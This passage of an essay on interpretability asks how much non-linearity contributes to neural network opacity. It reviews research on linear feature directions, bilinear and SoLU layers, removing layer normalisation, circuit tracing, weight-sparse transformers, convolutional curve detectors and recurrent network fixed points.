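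Language models have layers of both types. Their units with activation functions have fixed coordinates. The "residual stream", a list of numbers that each transformer layer reads and adds to, has no activation function of its own, and Elhage and colleagues see no reason to expect its individual entries to mean anything.

Mixed units matter much less in a linear network, because a reader can multiply the layers together and ignore the hidden units. In a non-linear network, this works only within a single linear piece, if the network has any. For a more general explanation, the reader has to find out what the hidden units represent. Non-linearity therefore makes foreign representation a more serious obstacle, even when something else caused it.

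### Features as directions in language models

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. If so, a weighted sum of the hidden values, known as a linear probe, can read a feature even when no single unit corresponds to it. One reason to expect features to be directions, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that each layer starts by computing weighted sums, so it can pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step. The network as a whole is still non-linear under this hypothesis. For example, "written in French" may correspond to a direction in the hidden values and still be a complicated non-linear function of the letters.

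*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence of such directions for sentiment, gender, latitude and longitude, political perspective and truthfulness, among other features. In one model, strengthening the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge.

A model trained on moves in the board game Othello represented the board linearly, by whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes for this distinction were 99% accurate. Researchers had first tried probes that told black pieces from white ones, which were right only 62% to 75% of the time. That result alone could have suggested that the model stored the board non-linearly.

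Some features have other arrangements:

| Feature | Arrangement | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, months | circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Position in a sequence | concentric layers, like an onion | recurrent networks |

The circle is a mild exception, since two weighted sums give a position on it. In the onion, the distance from the centre carries information, so a direction alone is not enough. Researchers found that in two language models the relation between countries and their capitals was linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives was not. The difference seemed to depend on how often the pairs occurred together in the training data.

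*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong claim that all features are linear directions is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that directions are a useful approximation for some features. Lee and colleagues point out that the weaker claim that some features are linear is almost impossible to refute. They want researchers to test one feature at a time, in a stated model and layer and on stated data. They also want researchers to separate whether the information is present from whether the network uses it, since the two are often confused. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the network uses it requires changing the hidden values and watching the output.

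Directions can overlap heavily and still be readable without a non-linearity. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its number of units, even if later layers read them only through weighted sums. This requires that few features are present at once and that small errors are tolerable. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, many directions can be nearly perpendicular, so each weighted sum picks up little interference. Non-linear reading still needs fewer units. Shi and colleagues report that the width needed to read k features present together grows roughly with the square of k for a single linear map, but roughly in proportion to k for a suitable non-linear method. The pentagon therefore somewhat exaggerates how much superposition depends on ReLU, because two dimensions leave little room for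 nearly perpendicular directions.

Even small interference can make it difficult to explain how a network works in general, and a network without such an explanation is still inference-opaque. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference a central problem for researchers trying to move from explaining one output to explaining how a model works more broadly.

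### Explanations that fit any network

If a network stores some features non-linearly, researchers might look for them with non-linear methods. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods can make explanations trivial.

To test whether a network works out an intermediate result and stores it in some part of its hidden values, a researcher can run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the researcher predicted. Because the part need not be a group of units, researchers usually apply a map to the hidden values before looking for it, and they usually require the map to be linear.

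Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if any reversible map is allowed, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for every possible output, some setting of the layer's hidden values produces it. So with no limit on the map, passing the test is no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

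They also tried this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which two people are introduced and one gives something to the other, so the next word should be the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose a name. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size that had random weights. These models could not do the task, so the match reflected what the map had learned. After training, the match was less accurate for the smallest models, which still could not do the task.

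In the largest model, linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly only after training, and they improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear representations but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the model performed the task, so they too may learn part of the algorithm themselves.

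Someone who uses a linear map to explain a non-linear network may miss a feature that the network stores in a more complicated way, but with a flexible map they may find a structure that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the two kinds of map. Méloux and colleagues had already found thousands of conflicting explanations for a tiny XOR network, and unrestricted maps allow even more.

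The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that someone could learn it from limited data. In practice, the learned maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences contained names missing from the data used to fit the maps. Testing on very different inputs can therefore expose some false explanations, but the researcher has to know which differences to test.

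## What happens when the non-linearity is changed or removed

Researchers can also replace a non-linear step in a network and see whether the network becomes easier to explain. If it does, that step probably helped make the network opaque. But it is hard to change the non-linearity without changing something else. Removing every non-linear step, for example, usually ruins the network's performance, and a network that can no longer do its task would probably be easier to explain anyway.

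Most of the experiments use transformers, which have other non-linear steps besides activation functions. Two of these are attention, which calculates how much each word draws on earlier words, and layer normalisation, which rescales the list of numbers that represents each word.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ means multiplying two lists together, unit by unit. It is a SwiGLU block without the smooth function, and the multiplication keeps it non-linear. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, chose it because linear algebra provides a way to take it apart.

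Each unit multiplies two weighted sums, so every output of the layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The weights on the pairs form a square table Q, and a standard theorem splits the output into separate terms:

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)².

The eigenvectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions, and each λᵢ, called an eigenvalue, gives the strength of one direction. For the product of two inputs, the formula becomes

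x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 3, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. The two inputs interact, but their sum and difference contribute to the result separately. In effect, each output is an additive model that applies a parabola to each of several weighted sums of the inputs and adds the results, so a person can read it in pieces, as Zerilli requires.

A single layer of ReLUs also produces a sum of curves, one for each unit. But the units' directions usually overlap, so many terms change together when the input changes. With eigenvectors, a reader can vary one term at a time, rank the terms by strength and ignore the weak ones.

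Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit had 512 eigenvalues, and only a small fraction were far from zero. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the top stroke and the next two to the bottom of the digit. In January 2024, Jermyn and colleagues had written on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had a mechanistic account of how even very simple networks classify these digits.

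Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to design faint patterns that made the network mistake other digits for a chosen one. They did this from the weights alone, without running the network. However, the eigenvectors looked most like digits when the training images included random noise. Without noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, so the layer was not solely responsible for the clear results.

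In a small language model trained on simple stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature that makes positive words more likely. It becomes active when a negation such as "not" coincides with input features that favour negative words. Two eigenvectors reproduced its activity with a correlation of 0.66. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split hidden values into many rarely active features, so this analysis did not rely on the weights alone.

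In language models, bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues expect that the negation circuit would be harder to find in an ordinary network, but their method doesn't work on ordinary networks, so they can't use it to measure the difference.

Depth is a bigger problem because each added layer doubles the number of inputs that can be combined. One bilinear layer combines inputs in pairs, two layers combine them in groups of up to four, and ten layers in groups of up to 1,024. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows as the number of dimensions to the power of the number of layers, which is about 134 million for 512 dimensions and three layers. The paper also reports that extra training can convert an existing language model from SiLU to bilinear layers, so these layers may be practical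 even if nobody can yet interpret a deep stack of them.

### Softmax linear units

An earlier experiment tried to make single units easier to label. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns the units' totals into positive fractions that add up to 1, and gives the largest total the largest fraction. Each unit then multiplies its own total by its fraction.

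| Totals in four units | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature that occupies one unit passes through the non-linearity almost intact, while a feature spread over four units shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving each feature its own unit.

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. With layer normalisation added after it, models with up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

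Some of the researchers judged whether units were interpretable by looking at text that strongly activated them, without knowing which model each unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 units from each model, so this nine-point gap could easily be chance.

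This result does not fit the idea that non-linearity and interaction always make networks harder to explain. A GELU unit's output depends only on its own total input, while a SoLU unit's output depends on the total inputs of all the units in its layer. SoLU therefore adds interactions, yet the units became easier to label. In a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU, the units were about halfway between those of the other two models in how easy they were to label, so part of the gain came from the normalisation, which is also non-linear.

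Some of the gain may have been an illusion, though. Layer normalisation enlarges lists of small numbers, so a feature that SoLU shrank can regain its size afterwards. Elhage and colleagues found signs that features spread over many units were passing through the network this way. Such features would be harder to notice than before because they show up only as weak activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a unit can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several others when weakly active.

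### Removing layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the list x, and γ and β are learned constants. Only the division by σ is a real obstacle, since one can merge everything else into the neighbouring layers. Suppose part of a network adds 6 to one number in the list. If σ is 2, the next layer receives an extra 3, and if σ is 4, it receives an extra 1.5. Because σ depends on the whole list, almost every part of the network affects how much every other part counts.

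In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Heimersheim removed this step from the smallest GPT-2 model by training it further on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did the same for all four GPT-2 models, up to the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ with a constant in one place, trained the model until it recovered, and moved on to the next. Replacing every σ at once damaged the model beyond repair. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models the same amount of extra training but left the normalisation in.

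The largest model had a loss of 2.505 without normalisation, against 2.480 for the comparison copy, so it gave the correct next token about 2.5% less probability on average. On a broader collection of text, its average loss was 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a tiny number of passages. Its median loss there was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

Baroni and colleagues then tested two tools on the smallest model. One, direct logit attribution, estimates how much a component, such as one part of the attention layer, directly raises or lowers the score of the correct next token. It treats the last σ as a constant. Its average error was 49% of the true effect in the original model, 58% in the comparison copy and zero in the model without normalisation. The error had to be zero in that model because σ really was constant. The tool also leaves out any effect a component has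 through later layers.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of copying some hidden values from one run of a model into another. It extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at the current values, so any non-linear step can make the estimate inaccurate. Removing layer normalisation, which some researchers had suspected of causing many of the errors, did not make the estimates more accurate. Baroni and colleagues suggest that other non-linear steps are responsible. If so, removing one source of non-linearity may not improve this kind of analysis while the others remain.

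Removing normalisation also changed how the models worked. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which rely on normalisation to adjust how sure the model is. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling three of them increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without normalisation. That version was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible tokens, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these models as substitutes for the originals. An explanation of the model without normalisation would leave out the confidence neurons, for example, because they no longer do anything.

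### Separating the switches from the sums

A ReLU determines whether a unit is on and, if it is, passes on the unit's total. *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality* (Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar, 2022) assigns these two functions to separate networks. A gating network determines which units are on, and a weight network with the same layout uses those units to compute the answer.

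They then removed the ReLUs from the gating network, which made it a deep linear network. In an ordinary ReLU network, whether a unit in the tenth layer is on depends on which earlier units are on. In the linear gating network, the layers combine into a single linear function, so each gate depends on one fixed weighted sum of the original inputs. The weight network's input is a list of ones, so information about the image reaches it only through the gates.

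The table gives test accuracy for one family of image networks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. Max-pooling is a non-linear step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear | 37.8% | 15.4% |
| Deep linear with max-pooling | 88.3% | 61.8% |
| Linear gates | 87.0% | 61.5% |
| Linear gates with max-pooling | 92.1% | 69.1% |
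| Ordinary ReLU network | 93.6% | 73.4% |

Linear gates recover most of the accuracy that a fully linear network loses. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues assumed that linear parts are easier to interpret and ranked the designs on that basis, but they did not measure whether people could explain the result. They also claimed that nobody needs to interpret the weight network, because it can be trained on a constant input, and with its layers reordered, with almost no loss of accuracy.

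That evidence shows that the gates carry the information about the image, but not that they explain the answer. Suppose a bank's network has one gate that is on if income exceeds debt and another that is on if debt exceeds 40,000. Both gates are easy to read, but only the weight network determines which of their four combinations lead to a loan. With 30 gates that are strictly on or off, there could be more than a billion combinations, and the weight network may treat any gate differently depending on the others. The design makes each gate easy to read but moves the interactions between gates into the weight network, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues set aside.

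### Holding non-linear steps fixed

Circuit tracing simplifies the analysis without changing the trained model. A feature in a language model is typically a combination of a great many units, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each unit has its own non-linearity. Tracing a feature through all of them tends to produce a circuit too large to analyze. A transcoder is a substitute for a layer, trained to imitate the layer's output with only a few of its own features active at a time.

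Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the layers of units in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with up to 30 million such features. They then ran the model on a single prompt, recorded its attention patterns and the divisors in its normalisation steps, and held both constant. With these fixed, the total input to a feature t is a plain sum over earlier features s:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ.

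Here aₛ is how active feature s is, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The sum also includes the words of the prompt and corrections for the substitute's errors. The only remaining non-linearity is the threshold that each feature's total must pass before the feature becomes active.

In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues traced how the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" leads to "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for producing that word's first letter in the right place, and these activate a feature for producing "DAG". The word "National" seems to contribute very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the model's attention patterns, which their method cannot explain because it holds them fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later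 extended the method to attention patterns.

Like the exact formula for one input to a ReLU network, the sum describes what happened on this prompt but not how far the prompt could change before the sum stopped applying. Ameisen and colleagues could also read connections that hold across prompts, but these were often harder to interpret because unrelated features interfere with one another. When they ran the substitute for the smaller model without corrections, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though they had selected the prompts to exclude easy cases.

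Even with most of the non-linearity held fixed, the diagram's size is still a serious problem. A short prompt can produce millions of connections. Cutting the number of features and other elements to a tenth typically loses 20% of the behaviour the diagram explains, and still leaves hundreds of elements and tens of thousands of connections. This supports Søgaard's claim that a large linear calculation can overwhelm a reader, although the reader can still look up any one feature's contribution.

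In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but this has proved difficult. Because the models are enormous as well as non-linear, we cannot tell from this difficulty whether size or non-linearity contributes more to it.

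### Keeping the non-linearity and cutting the connections

Researchers at OpenAI took the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). They kept GELU, attention and normalisation, but started with ordinary, dense models and forced more and more of the weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had just a few connections.

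The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping the loss at a set level, then counted the remaining connections. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model with a similar overall loss. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which showed that the model depended on them.

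The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit is positive after either kind of opening mark, while another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. At the end of the text, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit. The model then outputs the matching mark. A person can follow the whole circuit, even though it contains GELUs and attention.

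Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's values over all the preceding text, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens, but 0.02 among 100. They predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a new kind of error from a circuit requires understanding it fairly well.

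The figure of 16 should be read with caution because counting connections favours sparse models even when two circuits have equally many parts. Gao and colleagues removed units and other parts rather than single connections, and a dense model has many more connections between its parts. Training also left only about a quarter of the sparse models' internal values nonzero, so these models differed from the dense ones in more than their weights.

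*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later looked instead at whether single weights had explanations of their own. It covered several models, including a sparse and a dense model trained on the same simple stories. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had such an explanation, far more than in the dense models.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

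### Changes that come together

None of these experiments changed the non-linearity and nothing else.

| Change | What else differed | Same measure used on an ordinary network? |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers | noise during training, for the clearest digit results | no |
| SoLU | an extra layer normalisation | yes |
| No layer normalisation | a training penalty to keep the numbers at a steady scale | yes, with a comparison copy |
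| Linear gates | a second network with a constant input | no measure of interpretability |
| Sparse weights | fewer non-zero internal values, much more computing power | yes, but the measure favours sparse models |

Removing layer normalisation comes closest to a clean test, and the result was mixed, since one tool became exact but another did not improve. The sparse models show that a network can become much easier to explain while keeping its non-linear steps. But this does not settle the dispute between Søgaard and Zerilli, because cutting connections reduces both the number of parameters that matter and the number of interactions between inputs. A GELU unit with 1,000 inputs can make 499,500 pairs of them interact, while one with three inputs can make only three pairs interact.

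Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks that have the same number of connections but different shares of linear units, whose activation function is a straight line. The networks would have to do the task equally well, and researchers would have to count the parts of each circuit the same way. If circuits shrank as the share of linear units rose, the number of connections could not be the reason.

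## Convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks compared

Networks can use the same activation function, such as ReLU, but connect their units differently. In a convolutional network, for years the standard design for images, each unit takes input from only a small part of the layer before it. In a recurrent network, the units receive their own earlier outputs as input. If one design is much harder to explain than another when both use ReLU, the connections must be part of the reason.

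### A filter is a matrix with repeated weights

A convolution slides a small set of weights, called a filter, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The filter (−1, 2, −1) fits into the signal (1, 1, 4, 1, 1) at three positions. Each row of this table shows the weights the filter applies to the five inputs at one position, and the three rows form a matrix.

| Position | x₁ = 1 | x₂ = 1 | x₃ = 4 | x₄ = 1 | x₅ = 1 | Weighted sum |
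|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The result is highest where the signal has a spike. Convolution is linear, so a fully connected layer could compute the same result by learning all 15 entries of the matrix. A convolutional layer learns only three weights, because the other entries are zeros or copies of those three.

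The non-linear steps come afterwards. ReLU turns (−3, 6, −3) into (0, 6, 0), and max-pooling keeps the largest value, 6. Max-pooling can be written using ReLU, as max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), so it adds no new kind of non-linearity. It discards the spike's position, so the signal (1, 4, 1, 1, 1) also gives 6.

Convolutional and fully connected networks differ in structure but can use the same activation functions. Convolutional layers have far fewer weights to inspect. To turn a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels into one map of the same height and width, a filter covering 3 by 3 pixels needs 27 weights, while a fully connected layer needs over three million. Readers can also view a first-layer filter as a tiny image, because its weights apply directly to pixels. Later filters apply to the outputs of earlier layers, so pictures of their weights are much less informative.

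### A separate filter for every pixel

Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that remove noise from photographs. For any one noisy image y, a ReLU network computes an exact linear formula, A_y y + b_y. Mohan and colleagues removed every additive constant from their networks, which leaves

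f(y) = A_y y.

Each pixel of the cleaned image is now a weighted sum of noisy pixels, and the weights themselves can be shown as an image.

Suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, 12, 11, 50, 52, with an edge after the third. Averaging the third pixel with its two neighbours gives about 24, which blurs the edge. Averaging it with the two pixels to its left gives 11. The networks had learned to do something like this second kind of averaging. Their weights spread over uniform areas, avoided crossing edges, and covered a larger area when there was more noise.

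Mohan and colleagues also analysed A_y as a whole. For patches of 40 by 40 pixels, A_y could in principle preserve 1,600 independent patterns, but it suppressed nearly all of them. The few it kept contained almost the entire clean image. Doubling the noise roughly halved their number.

The paper calls a bias-free network "strictly linear", which is not quite right, since the two-unit network for |x| has no biases and is nonlinear. A_y can change whenever the image does, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their interpretations very local. In the example, the weights show that the network stopped averaging at the edge, but not how it detected the edge. Explaining that would require working out why those particular ReLUs were on.

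This method does not require convolution, because the formula applies in the same way to convolutional and fully connected layers. The weights are readable largely because the output is an image, and people know what sensible averaging looks like. A filter that turned a photograph into a score for "dog" would be harder to judge.

### Units that detect curves

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs (*Curve Detectors*, 2020). Each unit responds to curves of a particular orientation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them, and images with different labels turned out to have produced clearly different strengths of response. Simple drawings of curves raised the units' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above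 average, and colour and brightness made little difference.

ReLU caused few problems here. A unit's total before ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much each earlier unit contributed. They also looked at the negative totals that ReLU turns into zero, which show how close a unit was to becoming active. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they worked out the curve-detection algorithm from the weights and built an artificial version by hand, whose units responded to curves much as the originals did.

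Convolution makes a network easier to interpret because the same weights detect a curve anywhere in the image. A fully connected network would have to learn a separate detector for each position, and those detectors could work in different ways.

The units are not perfect curve detectors. The researchers estimated that clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of one unit's total activity, although they attribute part of the rest to labelling errors. Tiny changes in a curve's orientation could also change a unit's response dramatically. Other units in the network respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to split one of these units into two ordinary curve features and a leftover feature that responds to both orientations, and found further detectors for orientations that no single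 unit covered. These early examples are not a systematic survey, but they suggest that convolutional networks also spread features over several units.

### Scoring an image patch by patch

If interactions are the main problem, one remedy is to prevent distant parts of an image from interacting. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) does this with BagNets, which score each small patch of an image separately and average the scores. Each patch goes through many layers of ReLUs, but nothing outside the patch affects its score. A BagNet is in effect an additive model whose inputs are overlapping patches.

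On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, BagNets had the correct category among their top five guesses 80.5% of the time with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, and 87.6% of the time with patches of 33 by 33. The full images were 224 by 224 pixels. A network can therefore do much of this task without combining evidence from distant parts of the image.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches led to a decision. The network often recognised a tench, a kind of fish, by the fingers of the person holding it up. It mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of green cucumber in the picture. But the scores don't explain how the network evaluates each patch, because a colour patch of 33 by 33 pixels contains 3,267 numbers that interact freely.

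Brendel and Bethge then checked how much distant parts of an image interact in ordinary networks. They masked patches one at a time and all together. If patches do not interact, the separate effects add up to the joint effect. They nearly did in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper and more accurate networks. All of these networks use ReLU, so the activation function alone does not determine how far interactions reach.

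### Asking people to predict what units respond to

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a modern convolutional network with 89 million, and included vision transformers. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

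Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones in two networks, accuracy fell sharply, so the units were less understandable than they seemed from the 80% result.

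These results give little support to the idea that parameter count determines how readable single units are, though understanding a unit is not the same as understanding a whole network. They provide even less evidence about activation functions, because the newest networks in the study, which use GELU, also differ in their layers and training from the older ones, most of which use ReLU.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in the test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, which should have reduced participants to guessing. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because they could rule out images that resembled the weakly activating examples. The original study had put ResNet-50 ahead, at 83% to 80%, but subtracting the scores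 from the uninformative examples puts the transformer ahead by three to four points.

Colin and colleagues used a different test, asking participants to click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to be active. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and a score of 50 was chance. All six networks were vision transformers, yet one trained on labelled images scored 86 and DINOv2, a network of similar size trained without labels, scored 71, so neither size nor general architecture explains the gap. Networks whose features were active in small, confined areas tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.91, but it is tentative because it is based on only six networks.

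### Recurrent networks and their fixed points

When a recurrent network reads a 100-word review, it applies its activation function to its earlier output 100 times in a row, so the first word can affect the answer through a long chain of non-linear steps. ARC's networks for finding the second-largest number also work this way.

Since every step uses the same weights, researchers can look for fixed points, which are states that another step leaves unchanged. Take a single unit that follows

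h ← tanh(2h),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It has three fixed points, and close to each of them a linear rule describes what happens.

| Fixed point | What one step does to a small deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 | multiplies it by about 0.17 | the state returns |
| 0 | doubles it | the state moves away |
| 0.96 | multiplies it by about 0.17 | the state returns |

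If h starts at 0.01, it grows to about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.01, it settles near −0.96. The unit therefore stores the sign of its starting value. Three linear rules are enough to explain this behavior, however many steps the unit takes. Without the tanh, h would keep doubling, and no linear rule for h could have exactly two stable fixed points.

For larger networks, a computer searches for states that change very little in one step. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes a search that started from 10,000 states the network had visited. Researchers then calculate how a small deviation in each unit affects every unit one step later. These effects form a table J, known as the Jacobian, and close to the fixed point a deviation δ changes approximately as

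δ ← Jδ.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied this method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The fixed points lay roughly along a line. Positive words push the state in one direction along the line, negative words push it in the other, and between such words it stays where it is. So the network keeps something like a running total, even though its equations are non-linear. A simple total cannot handle "not good", where one word changes the effect of the next, and the 2020 work examined such cases.

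The Hartman–Grobman theorem partly justifies this method. According to *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021), the theorem guarantees that a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation close to certain fixed points. It excludes points where a deviation in some direction neither grows nor shrinks. Every point on an exact line of fixed points is of this kind, because a state pushed along the line stays where it lands. The theorem therefore does not cover the ideal version of the sentiment result, and researchers have to check how well the linear description fits.

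The search can also miss fixed points. With ReLU, one can find them all by solving linear equations for every on/off combination of units, but 30 units have over a billion combinations. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that far fewer are needed if the recurrent weights have low rank, meaning they combine only a few independent patterns. With two patterns, the number of combinations to solve grows roughly with the square of the number of units, which is 900 for 30 units. Simpler connections therefore make a network much easier to analyse, even with the same activation function.

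Researchers have even explained much of a recurrent network that plans ahead when playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck after a wrong move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes the network, which has three convolutional layers and runs them three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that many of the network's channels represent the direction in which the player is likely to move, either soon or later on. Each channel is a map of the board, so researchers can see the plan square by square.

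### Recurrences that are linear in the state

Some newer recurrent designs leave the activation function out of the loop. In the simplest case,

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ.

If the state starts at zero and the inputs are 4, 2 and 6, the final state is 0.25 · 4 + 0.5 · 2 + 6 = 8. Each input's contribution is independent of the others, and there is no need to search for fixed points.

Language models such as Mamba are more complicated, because the current input also sets the multiplier that determines how much of the old state to keep. A word that sets this multiplier to zero erases everything before it from the state. The recurrence is still linear in the state, but the inputs interact by multiplication. These models also have non-linear steps between their recurrent layers, so the whole stack does not reduce to one formula.

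### Attention and feed-forward layers

Transformers use attention instead of a recurrent loop. For each earlier word, attention computes a score by multiplying numbers derived from that word by numbers derived from the current word. Softmax turns the scores into fractions, and attention outputs a weighted average of information from the words, using these fractions as the weights.

If two words have scores of 2 and 0, their fractions are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third word with a score of 2 lowers the first word's fraction to 0.47, although its score has not changed. Once the fractions are fixed, the rest of the computation is a weighted sum.

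Attention would be nonlinear even without the softmax, because it multiplies queries, keys and values, which all depend on the input. If the layer also had no biases or normalisation, doubling all the inputs would multiply the output by eight.

A transformer's feed-forward layers are more like an ordinary network, processing each word's numbers separately with weighted sums and an activation function such as GELU. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *KAN* that these layers are typically harder to interpret than attention without additional tools. One reason, which Alves and Vicente (2026) mention in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, is that single units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Attention, by contrast, produces a table of fractions that shows which words each word draws on.

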